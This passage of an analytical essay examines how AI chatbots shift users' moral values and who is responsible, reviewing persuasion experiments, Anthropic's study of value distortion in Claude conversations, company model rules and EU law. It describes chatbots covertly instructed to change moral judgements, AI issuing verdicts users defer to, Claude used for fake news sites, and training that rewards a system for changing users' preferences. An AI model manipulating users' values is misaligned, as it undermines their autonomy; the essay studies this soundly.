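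Indirect programmes aren't entirely neutral either. Schaefer admits that members of some faiths, and philosophers who believe that some contradictions are true, would reject parts of the reasoning he wants to teach. The designers also can't check whether people's morals have improved, because they would have to judge this by their own moral views, which would make the programme direct. They can check only whether people reason better. Influence could still become concentrated, since a single reasoning course used everywhere would teach everyone its author's blind spots.

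### Young on responsibility without blame

Many diffuse influences are unplanned. A thousand radio stations may each cover crimes by refugees because such stories attract listeners, with no owner intending or foreseeing a change in the country's values. Blame applies to people who have done something wrong, and in this case there may be no such person.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed her social connection model for situations like this, most fully in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her main example is Sandy, a single mother whose landlord is selling the building. Sandy can't find an affordable flat near her work, and when she finds one further away, she can't pay the deposit. She may become homeless even though the landlord, the letting agents and the planners have all behaved lawfully and fairly decently. Young thinks Sandy suffers an injustice that arises from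 the normal actions of many people.

She contrasts her social connection model with what she calls the liability model, which covers blame as well as legal fault and compensation. Under the liability model, singling out wrongdoers tends to absolve everyone else. Under the social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, which they can usually do only by acting together. How much each person should do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to organise with others.

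By these standards, the national broadcaster has the heaviest duty, because it profits from the coverage and has the most power over what people hear. The small stations have lighter duties, and listeners and refugees' organisations also have some responsibility. The refugees have the greatest interest in change, but we can't reasonably expect much from people who are sleeping outdoors.

Christopher Kutz, whose work Nefsky discusses, shows how someone can owe something without having done wrong. Two friends go on a picnic, and while one fetches the drinks, the other ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket on it. Kutz thinks the friend who fetched the drinks owes the gardener some response, such as an apology, because the picnic was also hers. But the stations have no such common project. Young's model fits them better because it requires only that each station contribute to the process.

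A source with diffuse influence could have several duties of this kind. It should find out what effect it has, which takes more than an ordinary poll. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 58%, at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need to interview about 9,500 people before the change and another 9,500 after it. At £10 an interview, this would cost £190,000. No small station could pay that alone, but a thousand stations could share the cost at £190 each. They would also need a comparison group who heard less of the coverage, to separate its effect from that of other events, such as a recession. The stations should publish what they find so that critics can respond, and they should not all rely on the same supplier of news.

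In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that if responsibility is purely forward-looking, nobody is ever to blame for neglecting it. If a station ignores its duty this year, Young seems to say only that it still has a duty next year. Nussbaum argues that people who could have taken up their responsibility and did not are guilty of that failure. She seems right, and her view fits the case of the planner who learns what effect his bus route is having and doesn't change it. A station that nobody could blame for the original shift can later deserve blame for refusing to join the survey or for ignoring its results.

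Repair is harder than monitoring. Suppose the broadcaster discovers that it has reduced concern for strangers by 2 points. If it designs programmes to push the figure back to 60%, it is running a direct programme in Schaefer's sense, and its directors could be wrong about where the figure should be. They would do better to correct the faults in the coverage, for instance by reporting crimes by refugees in proportion to other crimes and giving airtime to people the earlier reports left out. Viewers might then return to their old values, but if they kept the new ones after hearing the other side, the broadcaster would have no duty to change them back.

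## How much do AI systems change people's values?

Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots, so even a small effect on each user's values could add up to a total effect as large as a national broadcaster's. Researchers have tested for such an effect in short experiments and looked for signs of it in real conversations. Some measured how people judge a single act, while others measured which general values people put first or what they think of a policy. A change in one of these needn't mean a change in the others.

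### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. The participants rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). They discussed four of the acts for five minutes each with a chatbot built on Doubao, a language model from the Chinese company ByteDance. After rating each of the other four, they chatted with the same model about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each act again right after the chat, and 47 of them rated the acts a third time 14 to 16 days later.

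The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, without revealing its aim. The average ratings among people who completed the follow-up were:

| | Before the chat | Straight after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
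| Small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The immediate shifts were 1.25 points towards strictness and 0.50 towards leniency. The paper reports that the effects grew over the following two weeks, but the design makes this doubtful, because the chatbot always argued in the direction that ratings tend to drift anyway. Extreme answers are partly due to chance, so unusually high ratings tend to fall when people rate again, and unusually low ratings tend to rise.

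Teng and colleagues checked for this by separately analyzing the small-talk acts that participants had first rated above or below 5. Those ratings did not change significantly during the session, so drift can't explain the immediate shifts. By the follow-up, however, the high ratings had fallen for the small-talk acts too, while those for the discussed acts stayed roughly where they were after the conversation. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between discussed and small-talk acts had also narrowed, so some of the 0.67-point fall over two weeks would probably have happened without the chatbot.

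Discussion alone might also have moderated people's ratings, since anyone who thinks about an act for five minutes may think of an argument for the other side. The comparison group made small talk about pets, so they had no such opportunity. A better comparison would be a chatbot that discussed the same acts without trying to change the ratings.

Even if the shifts lasted, they may not have been changes in values. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for leniency by raising points such as pressure on the wrongdoer and missing information. A participant who came to suspect that the manager had misjudged his relative's work might rate the promotion less harshly and still condemn favouritism as much as before. Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. Arguments for leniency did not significantly lower those ratings. Arguments for strictness raised them, but only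 the increase at the follow-up was statistically significant.

The participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the small-talk one, and the researchers infer from this that the participants didn't notice the persuasion. This is weak evidence, because people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them.

### Chatbots that follow a moral theory

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect more broadly in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.) They instructed two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to reason from opposing moral theories. The deontological version treated some acts as wrong whatever good they do, and the utilitarian version favoured whatever produces the most wellbeing overall.

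In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, and in the other half it would not. Someone who accepts the act only when it does more good than harm shows a utilitarian inclination, and someone who rejects it in both cases shows a deontological one. The researchers calculated a separate score for each inclination.

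Each chatbot moved people towards its own theory. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Drift is a less likely explanation for these shifts because the researchers assigned people to the chatbots at random and the two groups started out alike. But the participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

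The second experiment tested whether the effect extended to questions the chatbots had not discussed. It had 274 American participants, including a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Afterwards, everyone rated 11 proposed policies. The deontological chatbot strengthened people's deontological inclination by 0.77 standard deviations compared with the control group, and Lyu and colleagues estimate that this shift made them less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian inclination by 0.67 standard deviations, but this increase had no detectable effect on people's views about the policies.

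The influence spread to new questions, which suggests that more than memory was involved. However, the 11 policies, which included abortion rights, mandatory vaccination, government surveillance and gun restrictions, had little in common politically. The researchers suggest that the deontological chatbot made people warier of endorsing any change that might violate a moral rule. They measured policy views in the same session as the discussions, so nobody knows whether this wariness lasted.

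### Ten minutes with a neutral one

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested 200 American adults in conditions closer to ordinary use, in which chatbots usually have no secret instructions to change people's morals. Each participant read three real dilemmas, one at a time, and wrote advice for the person facing each. In one, someone had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live.

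For the second dilemma only, 150 participants first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending an action or advocating any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations on each side. After each dilemma, everyone rated from 1 to 6 how closely they resembled 19 short descriptions of people with various values. No description appeared twice. The main score was the average rating for seven descriptions about personal interests, such as achievement and independence, minus the average for ten about tradition, security and other people.

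Compared with reading the summary, talking to a model moved this score towards personal interests by 0.43 points (0.51 standard deviations) for ChatGPT, 0.38 (0.46) for Claude and 0.31 (0.37) for Gemini. People mainly rated success and influence higher and did not report caring much less about others. By the end of the third dilemma, which involved no AI and took about six minutes, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant.

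Rahman and colleagues compare the effect to a magnet briefly deflecting a compass. Under the definition of a value as a fairly stable standard, the conversations changed which values people had in mind but left the values themselves largely unchanged. A short-lived effect can still matter if it coincides with a decision. Someone who accepts a job offer ten minutes after asking a chatbot about it will still have the job when the effect wears off.

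### Why did some effects last longer?

| | Teng and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues, first experiment | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's instructions | Shift the rating | Reason from one moral theory | Help without recommending |
| Comparison | Small talk | Chatbot with the opposite theory | AI-written summary |
| What people rated or judged later | The same eight acts | The same 20 dilemmas | New descriptions of general values |
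| Later result | Ratings still shifted after two weeks, perhaps partly through drift | Smaller difference after two weeks | No detectable difference after one more task |

The obvious explanation is persuasive aim, since the two effects that lasted came from chatbots meant to push people in a particular direction. Rahman and colleagues mention older research without AI that supports this. A 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others still had a detectable effect on their reported values four weeks later. So a deliberate attempt to shift people's general values can have an effect for more than a few minutes, though that exercise was also longer than the chats.

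But the measures also differ. When people see the manager and his relative again after two weeks, the scene may remind them of their earlier conclusion, which they can repeat without having changed any general standard. The descriptions of values were new each time, so they gave no such reminder.

The neutral chatbots' effect may also have been shortened by the task before the final questionnaire, in which participants worked through a different dilemma that could have brought other values to mind. Without that task, participants might have shown more of the original shift six minutes later.

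These explanations are compatible, and the existing experiments can't separate them because the experiments differ in aim, measure and task all at once. To separate them, researchers could have persuasive and neutral chatbots discuss the same dilemmas with participants, then test all the participants two weeks later on those dilemmas, on new ones and on their general values. If the persuasive chatbots affected only the answers to the familiar dilemmas, they would have taught people verdicts on those dilemmas without changing their values.

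### Signs of influence in real conversations

Experiments show what a chatbot can do when instructed, but not how often people let one shape their values in daily life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for evidence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person's value judgement as distorted if it is "inauthentic", meaning it doesn't fit the values the person actually holds.

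Transcripts rarely show what those values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion, which they say arises when users let the AI make moral judgements for them. A smaller Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one sorted the rest into four levels of potential. At the lowest level, the AI helps people clarify their own values. A user who regularly asks the AI whether she is a good person might be a moderate case, and one who trusts only the AI's ethical guidance might be a severe case.

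Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, estimates that roughly one conversation in 2,100 has severe potential for value distortion, about one in 210 has moderate potential, and about one in 70 has mild potential. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, about 48,000 of them would have severe potential. In the moderate and severe cases, users typically asked whether they or somebody close to them had behaved badly. The AI answered with a firm verdict, such as calling a partner toxic, and the users seldom argued.

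Sharma and colleagues also searched for cases where distortion had actually occurred, using signs such as a user returning to express regret. They found none involving value judgements in this sample. They point out that this is not evidence that none occurred, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average for conversations with signs that a value judgement had actually been distorted. This second result is hard to interpret because regret was one of the signs, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it well.

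Ratings matter because companies use people's preferences to train their models. The researchers therefore tested a preference model, a system that predicts which answers people will favour, on 360 invented prompts designed to lead an AI to take over users' judgement. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how often this happened.

The classifier matched human raters to within one level in over 95% of cases. That is a generous standard on a four-level scale, since a conversation that a person rated moderate could count as a match even if the classifier rated it mild or severe. The main problem is that transcripts don't measure the user's values before or after the conversation, and better accuracy wouldn't solve this. A woman who asks whether her partner is toxic may accept the verdict in the chat and reject it by the evening, or she may accept it because she has believed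 it for years.

The method can also miss influence that occurs without users handing over their judgement. Conversations with the neutral chatbots in *Deflecting the Value Compass* briefly shifted participants' priorities, even though the chatbots gave no verdicts and left the advice to the participants, which resembles the lowest level on the scale. The classifier is even less likely to detect a lasting change that leaves the user content, because it relies partly on regret as a sign that something went wrong.

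### Opinions and the range of views

Researchers know more about how AI changes opinions than about how it changes values. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders. Immediately after a conversation, the AI had shifted attitudes by 12.9 percentage points and the humans by 7.3. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points and the humans' to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In another of the paper's experiments, neither AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision roughly four and a half months later.

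A person can change an opinion without changing any value, like the resident who opposed the hostel because of false burglary figures. Much AI persuasion seems to work through factual claims. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that people's attitudes changed more in conditions where they said they had learned more. But across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, larger changes in attitude did not go with larger changes in behaviour, such as signing petitions. Teaching people new claims may therefore change their survey answers without changing how much they care about the issue.

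Rahman and colleagues describe experiments in which people wrote with an AI assistant biased towards one side of a debate and afterwards reported opinions closer to that side. Most didn't notice the influence, and warning them about it didn't reduce it.

Other researchers ask whether AI makes people's views more alike. A review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), concludes that evidence of narrowing currently outweighs evidence that the models encourage diversity. But much of the research measures text rather than people's beliefs. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) examines the variety of claims in models' answers. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which using a model made people's writing more alike and influenced the views they expressed. However, people may accept a suggested paragraph to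 save time without agreeing with it.

People can also move in the same direction without becoming more alike. If three people score −1, 0 and 1 on personal interests and each moves up by 0.4, they remain as far apart as before. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the three models shifted participants in the same direction, but neither the participants' rankings of values nor the advice they wrote became detectably more alike. By the last questionnaire, however, participants who had used a chatbot differed less from one another than the comparison group did in how strongly they favoured some values over others, partly because these differences had grown in the comparison group.

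For a whole population, the common direction of the shift matters more than the lack of convergence. If the models' biases were independent, they would tend to cancel out, but in this experiment, switching from one company's model to another's would not have reversed the shift. The researchers suspect that the models share a Western emphasis on personal achievement. But any conversation about such a dilemma, even with a friend, might have the same effect.

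### Repeated use, human advisers and whole populations

None of the experiments on values included a human adviser, so they don't show which of these two possibilities is right. Teng and colleagues contrast their two-week effect with earlier research in which people who conformed to others' opinions drifted back within about three days, but that research used a different task. A fair test would give a human adviser and a chatbot the same instructions and dilemmas, and five minutes each. If both had the same effect, a chatbot would be no more persuasive than a human adviser in any one conversation, but it could still talk to far more people.

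The experiments also involved one session with a chatbot, whereas many users return every day for years. Multiplying the result of one session by the number of sessions would be a mistake, since a hundred shifts of 0.4 points would add up to 40 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Repeated shifts might accumulate for a while and level off, or shrink as people get used to the chatbot's habits. Or each might fade as quickly as the first. In that case, a person who consulted a chatbot before every important decision would keep deciding under its influence, even if a yearly survey found her values unchanged.

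To find out, researchers would have to measure people's values before they start using a chatbot regularly and again over the following months or years. They would also need a comparison group of people who didn't use one because, by chance, they had no access, since people who choose to rely on a chatbot may already differ from those who don't. The staggered introduction of China's new textbooks provided such a comparison. A chatbot that reached some regions or schools earlier than others could provide one too, though people without access might still pick up its views from friends who used it.

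## Who is responsible when an AI system changes many people's values?

Suppose a comparison like that shows that a chatbot with 50 million regular users has cut the share of them who think they owe help to strangers from 60% to 58%. Nobody planned this change. One company trained the model, another built it into an advice app, and the users asked the questions. A broadcaster's editors choose what it reports, but nobody at either company read the chatbot's replies before the users did.

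### What each party controls and can know

| Party | What it controls | What it can foresee | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training and general rules | Patterns across many apps | The model itself |
| Deploying company | The app's instructions, design and audience | Effects on its own customers | The app, or its choice of model |
| User | What to ask and how far to rely on the answer | Little beyond their own conversations | Their own opinions and habits |
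| AI system | The wording of each reply, as its training disposes it | Disputed | Later replies, but not its training |

The developer has the most control over the model's general tendencies. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a long description of the values and behaviour it hopes they will have. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which announced that document, claims that the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour, though the results may not always match it. In the document itself, *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as "ultimately responsible for Claude". One reason it gives for Claude to follow its more specific guidelines is that the company can see patterns across many interactions that single conversations may not reveal. This also makes the company the best placed to notice a small shift in users' values, so it would find it hard to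 claim that nobody could have checked for one.

Companies that build products on Claude must accept Anthropic's usage policies, and Anthropic holds that by accepting them, the companies take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms. They have real control over Claude's behavior and can, for example, switch off its habit of giving balanced perspectives in an app for debate practice. But a company with 10,000 customers could hardly detect a fall of 2 points, whereas the developer could pool evidence from hundreds of apps.

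Some users use AI to influence other people. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* describes a French advertising company that had Claude write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about twenty languages for some 70 fake news sites. The company chose the aim and the audience, so it is in the same position as the organiser in the imaginary town, except that it could produce its material faster. Anthropic's usage policy from 12 November 2026 groups its rules against such deceptive campaigns, political or commercial, in one section.

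Ordinary users have much less control, and some give up what they have. Sharma and colleagues found people who addressed the AI as "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not establish why. A user who stops thinking for herself may share the blame for what she then does, but that doesn't excuse a company that knows some of its customers behave this way and ignores it when designing its product.

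On Blomberg's account, an AI system could be to blame only if it grasped the moral significance of what it does and were capable of feelings such as guilt. Philosophers disagree about whether any AI system could meet those conditions. If one did, the developer might invoke the Voluntary Intervention Principle and argue that the model's reply was someone else's free act. But the developer trained the dispositions that produced the reply, much as Lewis's conditioners shape the people who come after them. Blaming the system also wouldn't reduce the developer's blame, since blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them, and the system would have no money to pay for repairing the harm.

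Anthropic writes as if responsibility could move from one party to another, arguing that if a user gives false context to get help, at least part of the responsibility for any harm shifts to that user. The user is certainly to blame for lying, but it is the company's reasonable ignorance of the lie that reduces its own blame. If the company knew that one in ten people giving a certain story was lying, their lies would excuse it much less.

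### Responsibility gaps and many hands

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for what a machine does because they can control it and predict its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning can behave in ways neither could have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

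Developers cannot predict every reply, but people can be negligent without foreseeing exactly what will happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that badly burned him. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords still found the workmen's employer liable because the workmen could have foreseen that a child might get burned. Likewise, a developer may have no idea that its chatbot will make people care less about strangers, but it can foresee that a system giving personal advice to 50 million people might shift their values in some direction, especially now that experiments have measured such shifts.

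The reply doesn't close every gap. If the developer tested carefully for shifts in values and found none, it would not be to blame for a shift the tests missed. It could still owe the cost of repair, and it would have a duty to act once it learned of the shift.

Responsibility is also hard to assign when the knowledge exists but no single person has all of it. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials, called this the problem of many hands. In an AI company, one team might remove dull replies from the training data while another asks raters which answer felt more helpful. A third adds a memory of past chats, and the company that builds the app gives the chatbot a warm personality. Each choice is reasonable, yet together they might produce a chatbot that flatters its users by confirming whatever they are starting to believe. Unlike Parfit's torturers,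 who all know what their thousand buttons do, these teams don't know what the finished product will do.

However, somebody decided to combine the parts and sell the result. Whoever had the authority to order a test of the finished product but did not is at fault for that, even if every team did its own job well. The more a company divides the work, the more it needs someone whose job is to examine the whole product.

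### How training can reward a change in values

Developers usually train an AI system to get a high score, which is designed to reflect what people prefer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that this method treats preferences as fixed, although they change and the system can influence them. The system's best strategy for getting a high score then depends on whether the score uses a person's earlier or later preferences.

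Their main example is Bob, whom a system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. At the moment, Bob would rate a step of conspiracy theories at −100. But the first step would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he would then rate each step at +100. Take leaving him alone as worth 0. Over two steps, the totals are:

| Whose preferences set the score | Leave Bob alone twice | Show him conspiracy theories twice |
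|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 0 | −100 − 100 = −200 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 0 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 0 | +100 + 100 = +200 |

If the system is scored by Bob's later preferences, it gains 200 points over two steps by converting him, whereas it would lose 200 for the same steps if his preferences stayed the same. A single step would gain it 100 points if the converted Bob scored it. If Bob instead scores each step as it happens, converting him nets zero points over two steps and 100 over three. The same scoring would reward the system for weakening his concern for strangers if it showed him stories that make refugees look dangerous instead of conspiracy theories.

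Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for step-by-step scoring, in simple cases where a person changes once and never changes back. If a system can achieve a higher average score after the change than it could without it, and it plans far enough ahead, then its best strategy is to change the person. For example, a change that lowers the total score by 100 points at first and then adds one point a day makes up the loss after 100 days.

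Making the system plan less far ahead does not always help. A system scored only on the next click may show clickbait, because the later loss of trust does not affect its score. Scoring everything by people's initial preferences can also go wrong. A therapy chatbot trained on what its client Charlie wanted at the start might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system scored on his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of setting the score and find that each risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

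They suggest that the usual method of training chatbots on human ratings resembles scoring by final preferences, because raters judge a reply after it has had a chance to influence them. That explains why training can reward flattery. It is weaker evidence that training rewards slow changes in values, since the raters are often not the people who will use the chatbot for years. Training doesn't reward a gradual shift in a customer's values unless the company also trains on its long-term customers' behavior. Recommender systems carry a more direct risk, because many of them learn from their own users' clicks.

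### Should such an incentive count as an intention?

By one common test, a person intended an effect if their plan would have failed without it. Bob's conversion looks intended by that test, since exposing him to conspiracy theories scores well only if he changes. But it's possible that nobody had such a plan. The engineers may have sincerely wanted Bob to be content, and the system may have no wishes.

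Suppose a bank director pays her staff £50 for every loan they sell. She doesn't want them to mislead customers, but they earn more bonuses if they do. If she discovers this and keeps the bonus because profits are good, she is like the planner who foresaw what his bus route would do and accepted it. At the bank, a salesman also decides to mislead each customer, but the AI company may have nobody in that role, so the choice of what to reward may be the only human decision that anyone can assess.

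An incentive to change people is therefore best treated as evidence of what a developer could have foreseen. The developer can examine a scoring rule before release without predicting any particular reply. If the developer finds that changing users would raise the score, it is reckless unless it tests for that change or alters the rule. It intends the change only if it chose the rule to change people, as a company might if it wanted customers to value shopping more.

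Users may have a complaint even if nobody intended to change their values. Gorin counts influence as manipulation when it fails to track reasons. Training that rewards an AI for replies people approve of, whether or not those replies give good reasons, selects replies much as a manipulator chooses what to say.

### What the companies' own rules say

Anthropic tells Claude that direct harms are generally worse than "facilitated harms that occur via the free actions of a third party". It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, and a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments without being asked with one who does so on the client's instructions.

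Neither pair of cases isolates the effect of the third party's free action. The burgling locksmith intends a burglary and the teacher presumably doesn't, so their intentions could explain the difference. A locksmith who taught the class hoping that a pupil would rob his enemy would look much worse, as Blomberg's Stringer does. In the other pair, the client owns the money and asked for the investment, so his consent may explain the difference.

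The rules on steering users' views are stricter. Claude may use evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest, but it must not exploit psychological weaknesses or create false impressions by selective emphasis. The speaker who told four true stories about refugees and hid the conviction rates would have broken these rules. Claude should also be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that nudging them could have "an outsized effect on society". Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, because its way of answering is more like a policy than a single choice.

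OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. Its 2025 versions prohibited models from steering users to serve the models' own agenda, including by emphasising some facts and leaving out others. They allowed general political persuasion but not manipulation aimed at a particular person or group. To avoid facilitating harm, models were to withhold detailed instructions for dangerous acts but could give general information about the same subjects.

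Rules like these show what a company wants its models to do, but not whether they do it. Anthropic's web page for the document, *Claude’s Constitution*, also says that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* reports Shany's complaint that the document gives little detail on how training uses it. He also thinks it avoids hard questions, such as what happens if Claude's loyalty to the company conflicts with its commitment to an information environment that people can trust. Publication does clearly affect blame in one way, because a company that has warned in writing about its model's effect on society can't later claim that it never thought of the danger.

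### Can a discount for facilitated harm survive at scale?

Treating harm through other people's choices as less serious may seem inconsistent with demanding special care because an AI system talks to so many people. Whether the two are consistent depends on what kind of discount the company applies to that harm.

Suppose a facilitated burglary counts a tenth as much as a direct one. If a chatbot gives a lockpicking lesson to ten million people and one in 100,000 uses it to commit a burglary, the resulting 100 burglaries count as much as ten direct ones. Discounting each facilitated harm is therefore compatible with taking scale into account. The two would conflict if the pupil's free choice were a complete excuse, because the burglaries would then count for zero however many there were. Anthropic avoids this conflict by listing closeness to the harm as one factor to weigh along with the harm's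 probability, severity and breadth.

The size of the discount is harder to defend. A locksmith with twelve pupils can hope that none of them is a burglar, but a company with ten million can expect about 100 burglaries, even though it can't predict who will commit them. Part of the locksmith's excuse is that he didn't know a burglary would happen, and that excuse weakens as the audience grows. A developer with good data should therefore apply a smaller discount than a locksmith would.

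The discount also doesn't apply to a change in users' values, because a gradual change of outlook, unlike a burglary, isn't anyone's free act. If that change is a harm, the system does it to users directly. The discount could apply only to what users do afterwards, such as voting to close a hostel.

### What would make a change in values legitimate?

A developer that accepts responsibility for its influence still has to decide which influence to prevent. In the essay series *The Value Change Problem* (2023), the researcher Nora Ammann argues that the legitimacy of a value change depends on how much the person could direct it as it happened. Someone who comes to love jazz after moving in with a musician can notice the change, think about it and go back to her old records. When a cult cuts a recruit off from his friends, he loses the means to correct his course. Ammann warns that AI systems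 may both cause illegitimate changes and prevent legitimate ones.

Carroll and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require a definition of legitimacy. A system may influence someone only if its behaviour is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. The test protects Bob because his present preferences rule out converting him. But it would also block a volunteer's honest arguments for the hostel if a resident currently preferred not to be persuaded, and doing nothing is often the only option that passes.

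Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think influence is unavoidable and try to set limits on it. They distinguish a person's momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values, and propose five constraints on how a system may affect them:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not set these layers against one another too much, as when a parent's longer hours at work undermine the family life the income was meant to support.
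- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not regret the course of events when looking back.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as lessons with a human tutor.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape those preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

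Reflective endorsement faces the problem of the grateful pupils, and by itself it would let the system convert Bob. The other constraints have to prevent that. Epistemic integrity probably would, because conspiracy theories are full of factual errors, but it gives less protection against changes that involve no false belief. Preventing those changes depends mostly on bounded influence.

That constraint limits both the gap from the baseline at any one time and the sum of the gaps over time. Suppose researchers measure a user's concern for strangers every month on a 100-point scale. A 2-point shift that lasts a year uses up 24 points of the total allowance. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit on single gaps to control the speed of change, but their formulation would let a system make the largest permitted change at the first step. They also compare *expected* preferences. If a chatbot were equally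 likely to raise or lower someone's concern by 10 points, the expected change would be zero, so the chatbot would satisfy the constraint.

Bounded influence is also a poor test of whether one person's change of values is legitimate. Shaw's reckless driver, who reformed at once after listening to a crash victim, changed faster than almost any limit would allow, yet on Ammann's account his change could be legitimate. The limit makes more sense as a precaution for a system with millions of users, whose designers can't examine each change and may be wrong about which changes are improvements. Kanwal and Tran argue that requirements should grow with a system's influence. They don't say how large the limits should be, and they admit that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences involve harm, as with addiction or discrimination.

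Sharma and colleagues take the more demanding position that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI which substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering them, even if the intention is good. That seems right for the user who asks whether to leave her partner. It is less convincing for a user who is losing his concern for refugees, because refugees also have a stake in what he comes to value.

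Kanwal and Tran's model also helps to assign responsibility. It separates what the system does from the structure of the interaction, which is how information is presented, options are framed and responses are requested. Training shapes the system's behaviour, while designers and institutions set the structure. A company that deploys the system with an added "Just tell me what to do" button has changed the structure, so it can't blame the system alone if its customers stop deciding for themselves.

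### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems. The ban applies if four conditions are met:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
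3. People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Because the rule includes the words "or effect", a company can break it without intending the distortion. The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but in its guidelines of February 2025 the European Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques that no human intended, for example because they earned good ratings in training. On that reading, a company could not defend itself just by showing that nobody had designed the manipulation.

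But the ban covers little of what happened to the 50 million users. It concerns decisions, and a person can hold a new value for years before it affects any decision that a court could examine. It also applies only when a system uses a forbidden technique. The neutral chatbots that briefly moved people towards personal ambition in Rahman and colleagues' experiment gave no advice and hid nothing, so they would almost certainly be lawful. The ban can, however, cover harm to people other than the user. If a system used subliminal images to turn residents against refugees, and the residents then voted to close the hostel, the nights the refugees spent outdoors as a result could count as the significant harm that the ban requires.

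### Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

American courts have begun to consider whether a company is responsible when the user's own act causes the harm. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs a service where people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer killed himself. She claimed he had become dependent on one of its chatbots.

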